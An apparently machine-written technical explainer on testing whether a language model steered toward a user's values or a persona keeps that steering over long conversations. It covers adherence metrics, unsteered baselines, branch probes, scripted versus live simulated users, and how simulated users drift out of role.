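# Testing whether a steered language model keeps to a user's values over a long conversation: simulated users, scripted dialogues and automated judges

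## What a persistence test measures

Developers and users can steer a language model to follow one person's values, play a character or keep to a set of rules. They usually do this with an instruction at the start of the conversation, often in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Sometimes they change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it produces text. Steering that works on the first reply may have little effect on the tenth. A persistence test measures how much of the effect remains as the conversation goes on.

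A user might want advice that puts tradition and family duty before personal independence. A description like this, naming the user's values and their relative weight, is called a value profile. Suppose this user has a job offer in another city, but their parents expect help with the family shop. A model that follows the profile would start from the duty to the parents and treat the move as the choice that needs justifying. Nine messages later, when the user asks how to word a reply to the employer, the same model may have gone back to telling the user to do what feels right.

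### The parts of a test

The target model is the steered model being tested. Researchers can write the user's messages in advance, creating a scripted dialogue, or they can use a simulated user, which is a second language model instructed to write each message in response to the target's last reply. A turn is one user message and the target's reply to it.

Each reply then needs a score for adherence, meaning how well it fits the steering. For the rule "always reply in French", a language detector is enough. Deciding whether advice puts family duty first requires interpretation, so researchers often have another language model, called a turn-level judge, score the replies, though it also makes errors.

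Last comes a rule for turning a row of scores into a result. Write A_t for the adherence of the reply at turn t, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a conversation of T turns. Two summaries are common:

- Average adherence = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T) / T
- Net drift = A_T − A_1, which is negative when adherence declines

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) used both for models they steered toward one of two opposed values, such as self-direction and security. Their A_t is the difference between the model's scores for the two values, so it can be negative.

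Each summary omits some information. Suppose adherence starts at 0.92 and is 0.64 ten turns later. The average is 0.78 if adherence fell evenly, but 0.67 if it fell to 0.64 at turn 2 and stayed there. Net drift is −0.28 in both cases, although the first user got several turns of the advice they wanted and the second got one.

The average can also make steering look successful when the score drops sharply after the first turn. Liscio and colleagues prompted the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction and had a simulated user press for security. The score fell from 2.10 at the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on, but the average was still positive.

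A test can also add up the departures over the whole conversation. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating dialogues between models with assigned personas, asks a persona the same questions at set turns. It measures how far each answer has moved from the one the persona gave before the conversation began, and reports the area under the curve of those distances. The area includes an early departure that later reverses, which net drift misses. But a brief large departure and a long small one can have the same area, so the scores are worth plotting turn by turn whichever summary is used.

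### Why the test needs an unsteered baseline

None of these numbers separates the steering from the conversation. A model with no value profile also gives some weight to family duty, and the weight may change as the user tells it more. Researchers can measure this by putting the same model through the same conversation without the steering. The result is the unsteered baseline. With B_t for its adherence at turn t, the steering effect and its persistence are:

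- Steering effect at turn t: E_t = A_t − B_t
- Persistence at turn t: E_t / E_1, the share of the first turn's effect that remains

Here is an invented case for the user with the family shop.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Change | Share of first value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered adherence | 0.92 | 0.64 | −0.28 | 70% |
| Unsteered baseline | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 | |
| Steering effect | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 48% |

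The steered model's raw score fell from 0.92 at the first turn to 0.64 at the tenth, so it kept 70% of its adherence. Without steering, it would have scored 0.30 at the first turn and 0.34 at the tenth, perhaps because the user had by then mentioned a parent's illness and any model would have given the family more weight. The increase due to steering therefore fell from 0.62 to 0.30, a little under half its original size.

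Correcting for the baseline can also reduce the estimate of fading. If the baseline had fallen from 0.50 to 0.22 and the raw score had dropped by as much as before, the steering effect would have been 0.42 at both the start and the end, so none of the drop would have been fading.

Unsteered models do drift this much. Liscio and colleagues ran conversations in which neither the assistant nor the simulated user was told to favour a value. Qwen3-14B drifted by −0.87 on the scale from security to self-direction, and by +0.97 on the scale from power to universalism (concern for the welfare of all). A researcher who had steered that model toward self-direction and seen a fall of 0.87 could not have attributed any of it to the steering's effect fading.

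A baseline can also show that almost none of the steering effect is left. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for steering through activations, includes a ten-turn test that uses concepts, such as superhero stories, in place of values. When the concept was named once, in the first user message, the replies scored 1.44 out of 2 for expressing it at the first turn, 0.64 at the second and 0.20 at the tenth. The unsteered model scored 0.16 at the tenth turn, so the steering effect was down to 0.04, although the raw score was still 14% of its first value. If the unsteered model also scored about 0.16 at the first turn, roughly 3% of the original effect remained.

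Prompted concepts sometimes last longer. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were both fluent and on the prompted concept fell from 91% to 71% over 20 turns. The user's later messages were fixed follow-ups that referred back to earlier turns, so replies already full of the concept could carry it forward. The conversations in *DIAL* consisted of separate requests. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the results, though the two studies also scored replies differently. A persistence figure therefore depends on the user messages and the scoring method as well as the model.

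The same ratio is useful when an effect comes from the user's own disclosures rather than from steering. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a user confides something painful and then returns to small talk. They measured the difference from a matched conversation that had stayed shallow throughout, and divided it by the same difference at the end of the painful episode. After four shallow turns, the median effect was 58% of its initial size.

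Baselines also show what a model's behavior drifts toward as the steering fades. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned fictional characters to seven models and held dialogues of more than 100 turns. As the characters faded, the replies grew more like those of the same models with no character, including in their typical words and how readily they refused harmful requests.

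Two papers report similar signs for values. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) reports that, in an early test on Mixtral-8x7B, simulated characters' value profiles moved toward a neutral profile, estimated from the model when it played no character. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) gave the model a target value and intensity only at the first turn of each 100-question conversation. The expressed value drifted toward neutrality whether the model had been told to favour or reject it, slightly faster when told to reject it.

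Persistence as a ratio is reliable only when the initial steering effect, E_1, is sizeable. If the model's default behaviour already matches the user's profile, E_1 is close to zero, and small errors in either score can change the ratio greatly. In that case it is better to report the steering effect itself at each turn. Matching the steered and unsteered conversations is also difficult with a live simulated user, because its messages depend on the model's replies, so the two runs diverge after the first reply.

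### The branch probe

This line of work usually starts from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wanted a test that needed neither human raters nor a paid model as judge, so they had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other was the target, each with its own system prompt.

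In one of their examples, the simulated user's instruction was to be very happy and respond with lots of joy, and the target's was to reply in French. The simulated user opened with a question about celebrity culture, and the two continued for eight rounds. (A round is one message from each side, which many later studies call a turn; Li and colleagues keep "turn" for a single message.)

After the conversation ended, the researchers went back to each round, kept the history up to that point, and replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what a tourist should do in London. The target answered, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that the text was French. The probe and its answer never entered the main conversation. We can call this a branch probe because each question sits on a side branch of the dialogue.

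The arrangement has two advantages over scoring the conversation's own replies. The question is the same in every round, so a lower score cannot come from a harder question. The test questions and answers also stay out of the main conversation. If the researchers had asked about London there eight times, the target could have copied its own earlier French answers.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, none of them a value profile, of five types: the language of the reply, its format, multiple-choice answers, facts to remember and the character of the agent. For some prompts, they designed the probe to make the target likely to break its instruction. For example, they asked a chatbot instructed to be relentlessly joyful about its most disappointing experience.

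On average across 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-16k held up better but still lost 10%. These chatbots are from 2023, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful.

Li and colleagues also proposed that falling attention to the system prompt causes the decline in persistence. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text when it chooses the next word. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within a reply but dropped sharply from one round to the next. They acknowledged that the two declines occurring together does not show whether one causes the other.

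They did not include an unsteered target. The omission matters little for "reply in French", because an unsteered chatbot in an English conversation would score near zero anyway, but it would matter a great deal for the user with the family shop, where an unsteered model already scores 0.30.

More recent work has combined the branch probe with a control. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied long sessions with a coding assistant at chosen points, asked each copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded it. They tested whether models keep the cautious manner their developers trained into them, in which they disclaim personal preferences. They did not test whether models keep to a user's values.

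One study asked a model the same question in a session of 9,643 turns and after neutral filler text of equal length. The model scored on average 0.72 points lower on a four-point scale in the session than after the filler. The filler controls for the effect of length alone, while an unsteered baseline controls for the effect this particular conversation would have on any reply. A thorough test of a value profile could use both.

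### When scores fall and the steering has not faded

Even with these precautions, a lower score at the tenth turn can have causes other than fading, such as a change in the simulated user. Li and colleagues noticed that their target gradually adopted the simulated user's instruction while losing its own. They repeated the test with no instruction for the simulated user and concluded that this adoption did not cause the drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues still object that when two models talk to each other, the effect of the dialogue's length can't be separated from the influence of one model on the other. If the simulated user in the family example grows more favorable to leaving, the target may recommend the move because the user now seems to want it. Subtracting a baseline removes this effect only if the user changes in the same way in both runs.

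Scoring can also change as the conversation grows. A judge that reads the whole history has more text to read at turn 10 than at turn 1, and may mark an identical reply differently. Length can affect simple counts too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks how often a model repeats itself, which tends to rise with every turn because there is more earlier text to repeat, so it also reports unsteered runs for comparison.

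Finally, the later questions may be harder. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of rule-following over up to 50 turns, models had more difficulty when rules accumulated during the conversation than when they received all of them at once. Later turns in such a conversation require the model to follow more rules, so a lower score there need not mean that the first rule has stopped influencing it.

Shuffling the questions, as in *VALUEFLOW*, stops difficulty from correlating with turn number. Testers can also ask the steered model each later question in a fresh conversation. *DIAL* did this with its own activation method and found that replies at turns 2 to 10 scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests asked alone, so the requests themselves did not explain the gap. In the family example, "Should I take the job?" lets the model put the parents first, while "Help me word my acceptance"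 leaves little room to do so. A test that always asks for the acceptance letter last will record a decline, even though the letter would have scored just as low if it had come first.

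## Scripted messages, replayed histories and live simulated users

Researchers can script the user's messages, copy them from an earlier conversation, or have a simulated user write them. This choice determines whether and when the user asks for help with an acceptance letter. It also determines how much of the conversation is the same for every model tested, and therefore how a difference between two scores can be interpreted.

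### How the three designs work

In a scripted dialogue, a program sends the target model a prepared list of user messages one at a time. It adds each reply to the conversation, then sends the next message regardless of what the reply said. The user messages are therefore the same for every target model, and for steered and unsteered runs of one model, so only the replies vary.

Scripted dialogues are less realistic because the user can't object to bad advice or answer the target's questions. If the fourth message is "Yes, I'll ask them to delay the start date" and the target never suggested a delay, the conversation stops making sense. Researchers get around this by writing questions that stand alone, or follow-ups vague enough to fit any reply, such as "Can you say more about that?"

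A replayed history fixes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. The researcher takes a finished conversation, often one between a user and some other model, cuts it off after a user message, and gives it to the target as if it were the target's own past. The target writes one reply, and only that reply is scored. The branch probe also tests one reply at a chosen point, but the target wrote the earlier replies itself.

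Some studies replay only the user's messages from an earlier conversation and let the target answer each one afresh. This works like a script, except that the messages were originally reactions to the earlier conversation's replies.

With a live simulated user, the researcher writes only an instruction for the model that plays the user, and perhaps an opening message and a list of facts to reveal. This model and the target model then take turns. The simulated user can object, agree or change the subject, as a person would. But two target models will usually get different messages from the second turn on, so a difference in their scores may come from the messages.

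| Design | The same for every target model | What varies | Model calls for ten turns, without judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | All the user's messages | The target's replies | 10 |
| Replayed history | Everything before the tested reply | That one reply | 1 for each reply tested |
| Live simulated user | The simulated user's instructions | Both sides of the conversation | About 20 |

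### Why the target's earlier replies are part of the test

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If one reply departs from the steering, it becomes part of the context for every later reply.

In the family shop example, the target is steered to put family duty before personal independence. The user describes the job offer, and the target suggests first finding out who could cover the shop. The user then asks, "What do I say to my father?" The target slips and proposes, "Dad, this is my life and I have to do what makes me happy." The user's third message is "Can you turn that into a short text?" The target complies, so its third reply also departs from the profile, and one slip produces two low scores.

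Suppose the researcher replays a history in which a different model answered the second message with "Dad, I won't go until we've found someone for the shop." When asked to turn that into a short text, the same target model writes something that fits the profile and scores well. The test therefore misses a mistake that this model would have made in use. The reverse can also happen. A model that would never have told the user to do what makes them happy can be given a history in which another model said so, and then shorten that advice as asked.

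In a scripted dialogue, the target's own second reply stays in the conversation, so the slip can affect later replies. But the user's next message is the same whatever the target says. A real user might answer "I can't say that to him", which gives the target a chance to recover, or might like the line and ask for more like it. A live simulated user can respond in either way.

### Three scripted tests of steering

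The 100 shuffled questions in *VALUEFLOW* each stand alone, and the model gets its target value only at the start. The paper's basic steering prompt tells the model that it is a person who, for example, strongly values or slightly rejects the welfare of people close to them. In the main experiments, a judge model ranked each reply among five texts whose support for the value was already known. It did this three times with different texts, and a statistical model turned the rankings into a score from −10 to 10.

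Models told to favour a value and models told to reject it both drifted toward neutral, which is better evidence that the instructions' effect faded than drift from one side would be. If the drift had come only from questions that favoured tradition, for example, both groups would have moved toward tradition. The models told to reject a value returned to neutral slightly faster, which could mean that the questions also had a small effect in favour of the value.

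In the paper's single-question tests, unsteered replies leaned one way on a value when the question was closely related to it, but stayed near neutral when the question was unrelated. Shuffling the questions matters because a script with all the related ones at the start would show a decline even in an unsteered model.

Asking a hundred separate questions tests whether an instruction keeps its effect after a lot of other text, much of it written by the model, but not what happens when a user keeps returning to the same decision in a long conversation about one problem.

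*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* came closer to a conversation by using 19 fixed follow-up messages. These named no subject, so the same list could follow any opening request. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B toward five topics, including islands, mathematics and negative reviews of art. They wrote six opening requests for each topic, giving 30 conversations per steering method. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for topic and for fluency, and a reply passed if it got at least 1 on both.

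With a system prompt, the model's pass rate averaged 91% over the first three turns and 71% over the last three. Averaging over three turns limits the influence of any single unusual turn. The unsteered model passed 2% of the time in both periods, so the steering effect fell from 89 points to 69, or about 78% of its initial size.

Because every method faced the same follow-ups, the script also showed that different kinds of steering fail differently. Prompted replies stayed fluent but drifted off topic. Contrastive activation addition, a standard method of adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, kept about half its replies on topic throughout, but the fluent share fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The paper's own activation method fell from 93% to 80% on the combined measure, but its on-topic share rose from 95% to 98%, so a researcher who scored only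 the topic would have missed the decline.

That method's final nine-point lead over prompting is less certain than prompting's 20-point fall. Each final figure is based on 90 replies. Even if the replies were independent, the lead would have a standard error of about six points, and replies from the same conversation are not independent.

In *DIAL*, only the first of ten messages named the concept, and almost none of the effect remained by the last. With a script, a researcher can easily investigate such a drop by restating the instruction in every message and leaving the rest unchanged. If adherence returns to its first-turn level, the model can still follow the instruction at turn 10, and the problem is the distance from the original statement. If adherence stays low, something else in the conversation is interfering.

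*DIAL*'s own steering method works somewhat like constantly restating the instruction. A small trained network reads the instruction and adjusts the model's internal state at every token (a word or piece of a word). Later replies in a conversation still scored lower than replies to the same requests asked alone. The steering was renewed at every token, so distance from the instruction can't fully explain the drop. But the researchers trained the network only on single-turn replies, so the drop may partly reflect its unfamiliarity with long conversations.

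### What a borrowed history changes

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares scripted, replayed and live user messages on the same tasks. It tests whether a model's last reply still takes account of what the user said earlier, but does not steer models toward values. In one scenario, a bakery owner with two part-time employees asks about a small partnership with a coffee shop. In later messages, the owner adds daily 6 a.m. deliveries, a staffed counter, catering and subscription boxes, and in the last one asks for a rollout plan. The model passes if it points out that the plan is now too big for the bakery.

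The researchers ran 200 matched cases in four ways. Their "fixed disclosure" is a kind of script that uses templates to present the facts planned for each turn.

| How the target got the user's side | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Whole history replayed, target writes only the last reply | 32.5% |
| User's messages replayed, target writes every reply | 35.0% |
| Live simulated user | 36.5% |
| Fixed disclosure | 43.5% |

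Fixed disclosure was the easiest condition, with scores seven points higher than with the live user. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates, where every fact appears plainly and in its planned place, while a live user may rephrase a fact or leave it out. A scripted test of a value profile could be too easy for the same reason. If the user in the family example keeps mentioning the parents in clear, complete sentences, those messages remind the model of the profile.

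The other three rates are close together. Replayed messages and a live user differ by three cases out of 200, so replaying looks harmless on these averages.

But the averages hide large changes in individual results. Chen and colleagues picked pairs of models where one had passed a scenario with a live user and the other had failed it. They gave each model only the user's messages from the other's conversation, and then the whole history. As a control, they also gave models their own earlier conversations.

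| What the target received | Failing model now passes | Passing model now fails | Result changes with the model's own earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Some change was to be expected, because a model that failed through bad luck may pass on a second attempt. But when a model was given the other model's whole history, about six in ten results switched to match the other model's result. None did in the control, where each model was given its own whole history, which suggests that luck explains few of the switches. The switches went in both directions, so they could largely cancel out in an average.

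Even the user's messages alone had a large effect, which makes sense if the simulated user was reacting to the first model. A user who has just heard three warnings about staffing will write about staffing, and those messages help a second model that would never have raised the subject.

A swap like this changes many things at once, including which facts appear in the conversation. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of how the earlier replies were written. They studied role-play, in which the model speaks as a fictional character, and scored the quality of each reply from 1 to 5, so this study did not test values either.

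One study took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and had the character's replies rewritten in two versions, one specific and true to the character, the other generic and repetitive. Both versions kept all the user's messages and every plot event. Four models continued each version from 20 points in each conversation, which gave 100 replies per model and version. The new replies were never added to the history, so each was a separate test.

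| Model | After good replies | After poor replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |

All four models wrote worse replies after a poor history, but some declined much more than others. The gap between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro more than doubled, from 0.37 points after the good replies to 0.84 after the poor ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good replies and practically tied with it after the poor ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that Claude ranked lower after the poor replies, but the difference was only 0.01 points.

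The paper also reports that good histories raised scores by 0.21 and poor ones lowered them by 0.13, relative to the original conversations. These two figures are harder to interpret than the difference between the good and poor versions, because the four models never continued the original histories. Their scores are instead compared with those of a single set of 100 replies, the same for all four models.

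The judge also read the history, so the judging might have caused part of the difference. To check, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies the same and swapped the histories that the judge saw.

| History shown to the judge | Reply written after poor history | Reply written after good history |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| Poor | 4.30 | 4.50 |

The weaker replies scored 4.30 when the judge saw the poor history and 3.85 when it saw the good one. The researchers attribute this to contrast, because a bland reply stands out more after vivid ones. Replies written after a good history still scored about half a point higher on average, whichever history the judge saw. The earlier replies had therefore changed what the models wrote, and the contrast in judging had made the change look smaller than it was.

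The same contrast could distort a persistence test in which the judge reads the whole conversation. The first weak reply after several strong ones would get an especially low score. Once most replies were weak, another would look normal, and the measured decline would level off even if the model was still getting worse. Neither study measured value profiles, so we don't know how large either effect would be for them.

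### What a live user costs

With a live simulated user, the tested model writes all of its own replies, but the simulated user is a second model that can fail. Chen and colleagues checked by hand whether their simulated users had revealed the necessary facts and asked the final question without giving away the answer. A model that knew the whole scenario and chose its own messages succeeded in 3 of 40 conversations. It succeeded in 14 when it had a plan for each turn, written in advance.

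Their own simulator reached 35. It uses one call to a language model to interpret the target's reply, then applies fixed rules to choose what the user does next, such as correcting a mistake or revealing a fact. A second call writes the message. Without this kind of control, a live test may end before the user asks the question the researcher wanted to score.

An average conversation lasted 9.1 turns and needed 17.2 calls to the simulated user's model. Chen and colleagues estimate that the conversations for their original comparison of 12 models on 490 scenarios cost about $300, or roughly five cents each. The estimate excludes the cost of judging and of two small models that they ran themselves. Costs rise faster than the number of turns because later calls have to process a longer conversation.

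Live conversations also differ from run to run, which makes comparisons noisier, but repeating them shows how large the differences are. Zhu and colleagues tested 16 models with five simulated users and ten characters, running every combination twice, for a total of 1,600 live conversations. The rankings of the models in the two runs had correlations of at least 0.959 on each measure. This consistency is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but may not be enough to separate two with nearly equal scores. It also doesn't show whether the simulated users resemble people, since any bias they had would appear in both runs.

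### Choosing a design

A script is usually the best starting point for comparing models or steering methods, because every target gets the same messages and continues from its own earlier replies. A replayed history holds more constant, since everything before the tested reply is identical, but it favours models that cope well with the borrowed replies. Researchers who use one should repeat the test with histories from several models and report the results for each model's histories separately.

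Replayed histories are more useful for finding a cause because they let the researcher change one thing at a time. To learn how much a single slip matters, a researcher can take a conversation in which the target kept to the profile, replace its second reply with one that breaks the profile, and compare the later replies. With a live user, the slip would also change the user's messages, and its direct effect on the target would be hard to separate from the effect of those messages.

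Another way to look for a cause is to remove the conversation. Chen and colleagues took 320 cases in which models had failed consistently over several turns, and put all the user's facts and the final question into one message. The models then passed half of the cases. They passed 81% of those where the user had changed or withdrawn requirements, but under 2% of those where the user had moved on to carrying out a plan without settling whether it was sound. In the cases that passed, the difficulty came from the conversation and not from the final request alone.

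However, the single message removes both the target's earlier replies and the spread of facts over many turns. A researcher can separate these effects with a replayed history that keeps the user's messages in place and corrects only the target's earlier replies. If the last reply then improves, the target's earlier mistakes were part of the problem.

To predict what will happen in use, a test needs a simulated user who can react, including by leaving. A scripted user will ask 100 questions however bad the answers are, while the simulated users that Zhu and colleagues trained could end the conversation. Letting users leave makes the test more realistic but makes drift harder to estimate. If users tend to leave after a slip, the conversations that reach turn 10 are mostly those in which the target model did well, so average adherence at turn 10 will look too high. A live test should therefore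 report how many conversations reached each turn alongside the scores.

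## Instructing a simulated user and keeping it in role

A live simulated user is a prompted language model, like the target model, and it can drift too. Its drift may lower the target's scores even if the steering has kept its full effect. Testers therefore need instructions that keep the simulated user in role, and evidence that it followed them.

### What the instructions contain

Here is a short specimen for the family shop example, written for a ten-turn test:

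> You are 29 and live near your parents, who run a small shop and expect your help. You believe that duty to parents comes before a career, and nothing in this conversation changes that. You have a job offer in another city and want help deciding what to do and what to tell people. In your first message, mention only the offer and the shop. In message 4, say that your father is ill. In message 7, say that the employer wants an answer by Friday. Don't invent other important facts. If asked for one, say you don't know. Write one to three informal sentences and ask for one thing at a time. Never give advice, list options or explain your values. If a reply puts your own wishes first, say once that it doesn't feel right, then go on to your next question. Don't say how to fix it. Write ten messages, then stop.

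According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the most common simulator design only tells a model that it is role-playing a human user and gives it an intent. Some versions take the first message from a real conversation or add a persona, such as an impatient user. When software assembles the persona from random traits, the persona needs a plausibility check. *SPASM* uses a second model to reject combinations such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension.

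The example user holds the values in the profile but never states them, because repeatedly writing "family comes first" would steer the target model again.

Fixing when facts appear makes conversations easier to compare. The father's illness could raise the unsteered baseline too, so it has to come up at the same turn in the steered and unsteered runs. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a test of how chatbots affect people's well-being, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) similarly gave the simulated user an objective for certain turns, such as stressing a deadline, and let it choose the words. With these cues, pairs of repeated conversations differed 6.1% of the time in which objectives the user had covered, compared with 18.9% without them.

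Style instructions mostly call for short, casual messages. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also used software to alter capitals, punctuation and the occasional letter. This made no clear difference to how many failures the test found, so typing errors may matter less than what the user says.

Deciding how the user should react to a bad reply is harder. A user who explains what was wrong steers the target again, so later scores partly measure how well the target responds to correction. But if the user says nothing, the target may treat the silence as approval. As a compromise, the user in the specimen objects once, mildly, without explaining why. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wanted to expose failures, so they told their simulator to persist and to change tactics when the target deflected. Experts from the project rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of 86 conversations. If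 pressure like this builds up during a persistence test, its effect is hard to separate from that of a longer conversation.

The conversation also needs a rule for stopping. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) had simulators send a stop word in a message of its own, because adding it to a question would end the conversation before the target could answer. *SPASM* leaves the decision to a separate model, which reads the last few messages and checks that the user has clearly finished. Stopping after a fixed number of messages is less realistic, but it gives every conversation a score at every turn.

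### How simulators fail

Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, played customers with goals such as returning one item and exchanging another. Forgetting or confusing parts of the goal made up 33% of the failures. Another 23% were contradictions, such as making up credit card details when the user was supposed to have none. In 21% the simulator stopped too early or carried on until the limit. The rest came from running out of turns (12%) or giving one part of the goal too much priority (11%).

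To track such failures automatically, the researchers split each goal into facts about the person, rules of behaviour, tasks, requirements and preferences, and had a language model update the status of each one after every turn. Facts and rules started as "aligned" and switched permanently to "misaligned" at the first breach. A task counted as a success if the user completed it, or made a fair attempt but was blocked by something outside their control.

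Given only the initial prompt, five models failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, averaged over the five kinds. Across three sets of goals, their success rates were at least 78% for tasks but only 18% to 66% for rules, such as revealing little about oneself. This is a problem for persistence tests, where keeping the simulated user's beliefs and manner consistent matters more than completing a task such as making a booking.

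The permanent switch makes these rates look worse than a count of bad messages would. A simulator that broke a rule in 5% of its messages, independently each time, would break it at least once in 40% of ten-turn conversations. The figures for rules are also the least certain, because human annotators agreed with the automatic status only 72.7% of the time for rules, compared with 85.7% overall.

Showing the simulator the current status of its goal before each message raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. On the hardest set of goals, the share of rules that Llama-3.3-70B kept rose from 31% to 64%. Repeating the original goal without any tracking raised it to 60%, so most of the gain came from the reminder. But the status report lowered Gemma-3-27B's average on the same goals from 83% to 74%, so it is worth testing a reminder before relying on it. *Prompting Against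 Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) also found that reminders reduced, but did not end, simulated students' drift from their assigned traits.

The largest gain, 14.1 points, came from training. Mehri and colleagues fine-tuned the two small models on conversations produced with the tracker's help, then used the tracker's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates on the hardest goals.

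| Simulator | Facts about the person | Rules of behaviour | Tasks | Average of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 54.7% | 18.0% | 78.4% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 51.8% | 34.0% | 98.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 73.6% | 35.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 59.0% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 80.0% |

Both models got better at tasks and rules but less consistent with the facts about the person they were playing. Someone choosing a simulator by its average score would miss the loss of consistency.

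These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer simulators seem to make fewer serious mistakes. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, annotators found that 4 of 194 conversations contained user errors that could prevent success. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, reports 4 wrong replies out of 312. But the annotators for *τ-Knowledge* treated an inconsistency as harmless if the agent could still complete the task. A simulated user who gradually stopped caring about the shop could pass that check and still spoil a persistence test.

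Another failure is acting like an assistant. Developers train chat models to help users, so a model playing a user may start helping too. In the family example, it might write, "Great plan! Have you considered asking a cousin to cover Saturdays?" Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this habit in a model's activations. They had the model reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction that corresponds to the user's role. Activation along this direction weakened as simulated conversations went on.

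Adding the direction back made the simulated user's messages shorter and more casual. But it also exaggerated the behaviour in the user's instructions, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users, so the correction can introduce a new departure from the role.

Message labels can also confuse a model about its role. Chat models normally see each earlier message labelled as the user's or the assistant's, which may not match the part the model is playing. *SPASM* relabels the history for each model as "self" and "partner". Human annotators found that a speaker took on the other's role at least once in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, all false alarms by the annotators' standard.

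A simulator may also refer to things that never happened, such as thanking the target for a letter it didn't write. *ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which generates training conversations for computer-using agents, reduces this risk by basing each user message on the actual results of the agent's actions.

Softening is harder to notice because every message can sound natural. One of Mehri and colleagues' simulated customers accepted a refund in store credit, although its goal ruled that out. The user with the family shop might at first refuse to leave until someone can cover for them, then agree by turn 8 that their parents will manage. People change their minds, so the instructions have to specify whether this user is allowed to.

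### Why a changed user looks like fading

Suppose the steering doesn't fade at all. The target scores 0.80 when the user still treats the parents' needs as important, and 0.50 when the user writes as if the move were already decided. The simulator is in role in 95% of conversations at turn 1 and in 50% by turn 10.

- Average adherence at turn 1 = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.785
- Average adherence at turn 10 = 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.65

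Net drift is −0.135, and all of it comes from the simulated user. Comparing against an unsteered baseline corrects for this only if the simulated user softens equally in both runs.

The opposite error can also occur when a simulator starts writing like an assistant. It may write balanced summaries that mention duty to one's parents, which bring the profile's values back into the conversation. Adherence then stays high even though the original instruction has lost much of its influence.

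Comparing only the turns where the user stayed in role would give 0.80 at both ends of this example. That comparison is less reliable with real data, because the target may have caused the user to slip out of role by telling them to put themselves first. Leaving out those conversations would then remove some of the target's worst replies.

### Choosing a simulator and following its persona

To choose their simulator, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had six models play the user in ten scenarios each. Five experts from the project rated the realism of the user's behaviour from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced it. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and Grok 4.3 came second, at 0.04. In a later check of 86 conversations, experts rated the user somewhat or very realistic in 81%.

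Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the ratings. But the comparison is small, with only ten scenarios per model, and a simulated user may seem very realistic without staying in role, for example by giving in politely. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the ten models under test, so in some conversations it was talking to itself. This could matter because role confusion in *SPASM* depended on the partner. When GPT-4o-mini played the client, annotators found confusion in 82% of its conversations with another copy of itself and 57% of those with Qwen-Plus.

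Testers can also track the persona during the conversation. *SPASM* repeatedly asks the speaker about the values that guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. As in a branch probe, these questions stay outside the dialogue. To compare the answers, software converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

With the relabelled history, answers about values and coping changed less for all three models tested. DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about motivation showed no reliable difference. The measure is easy to compute, but it treats every change in meaning alike. The user in the family example might describe the same sense of duty in quite different terms after mentioning the father's illness, so someone still has to read the answers that changed most.

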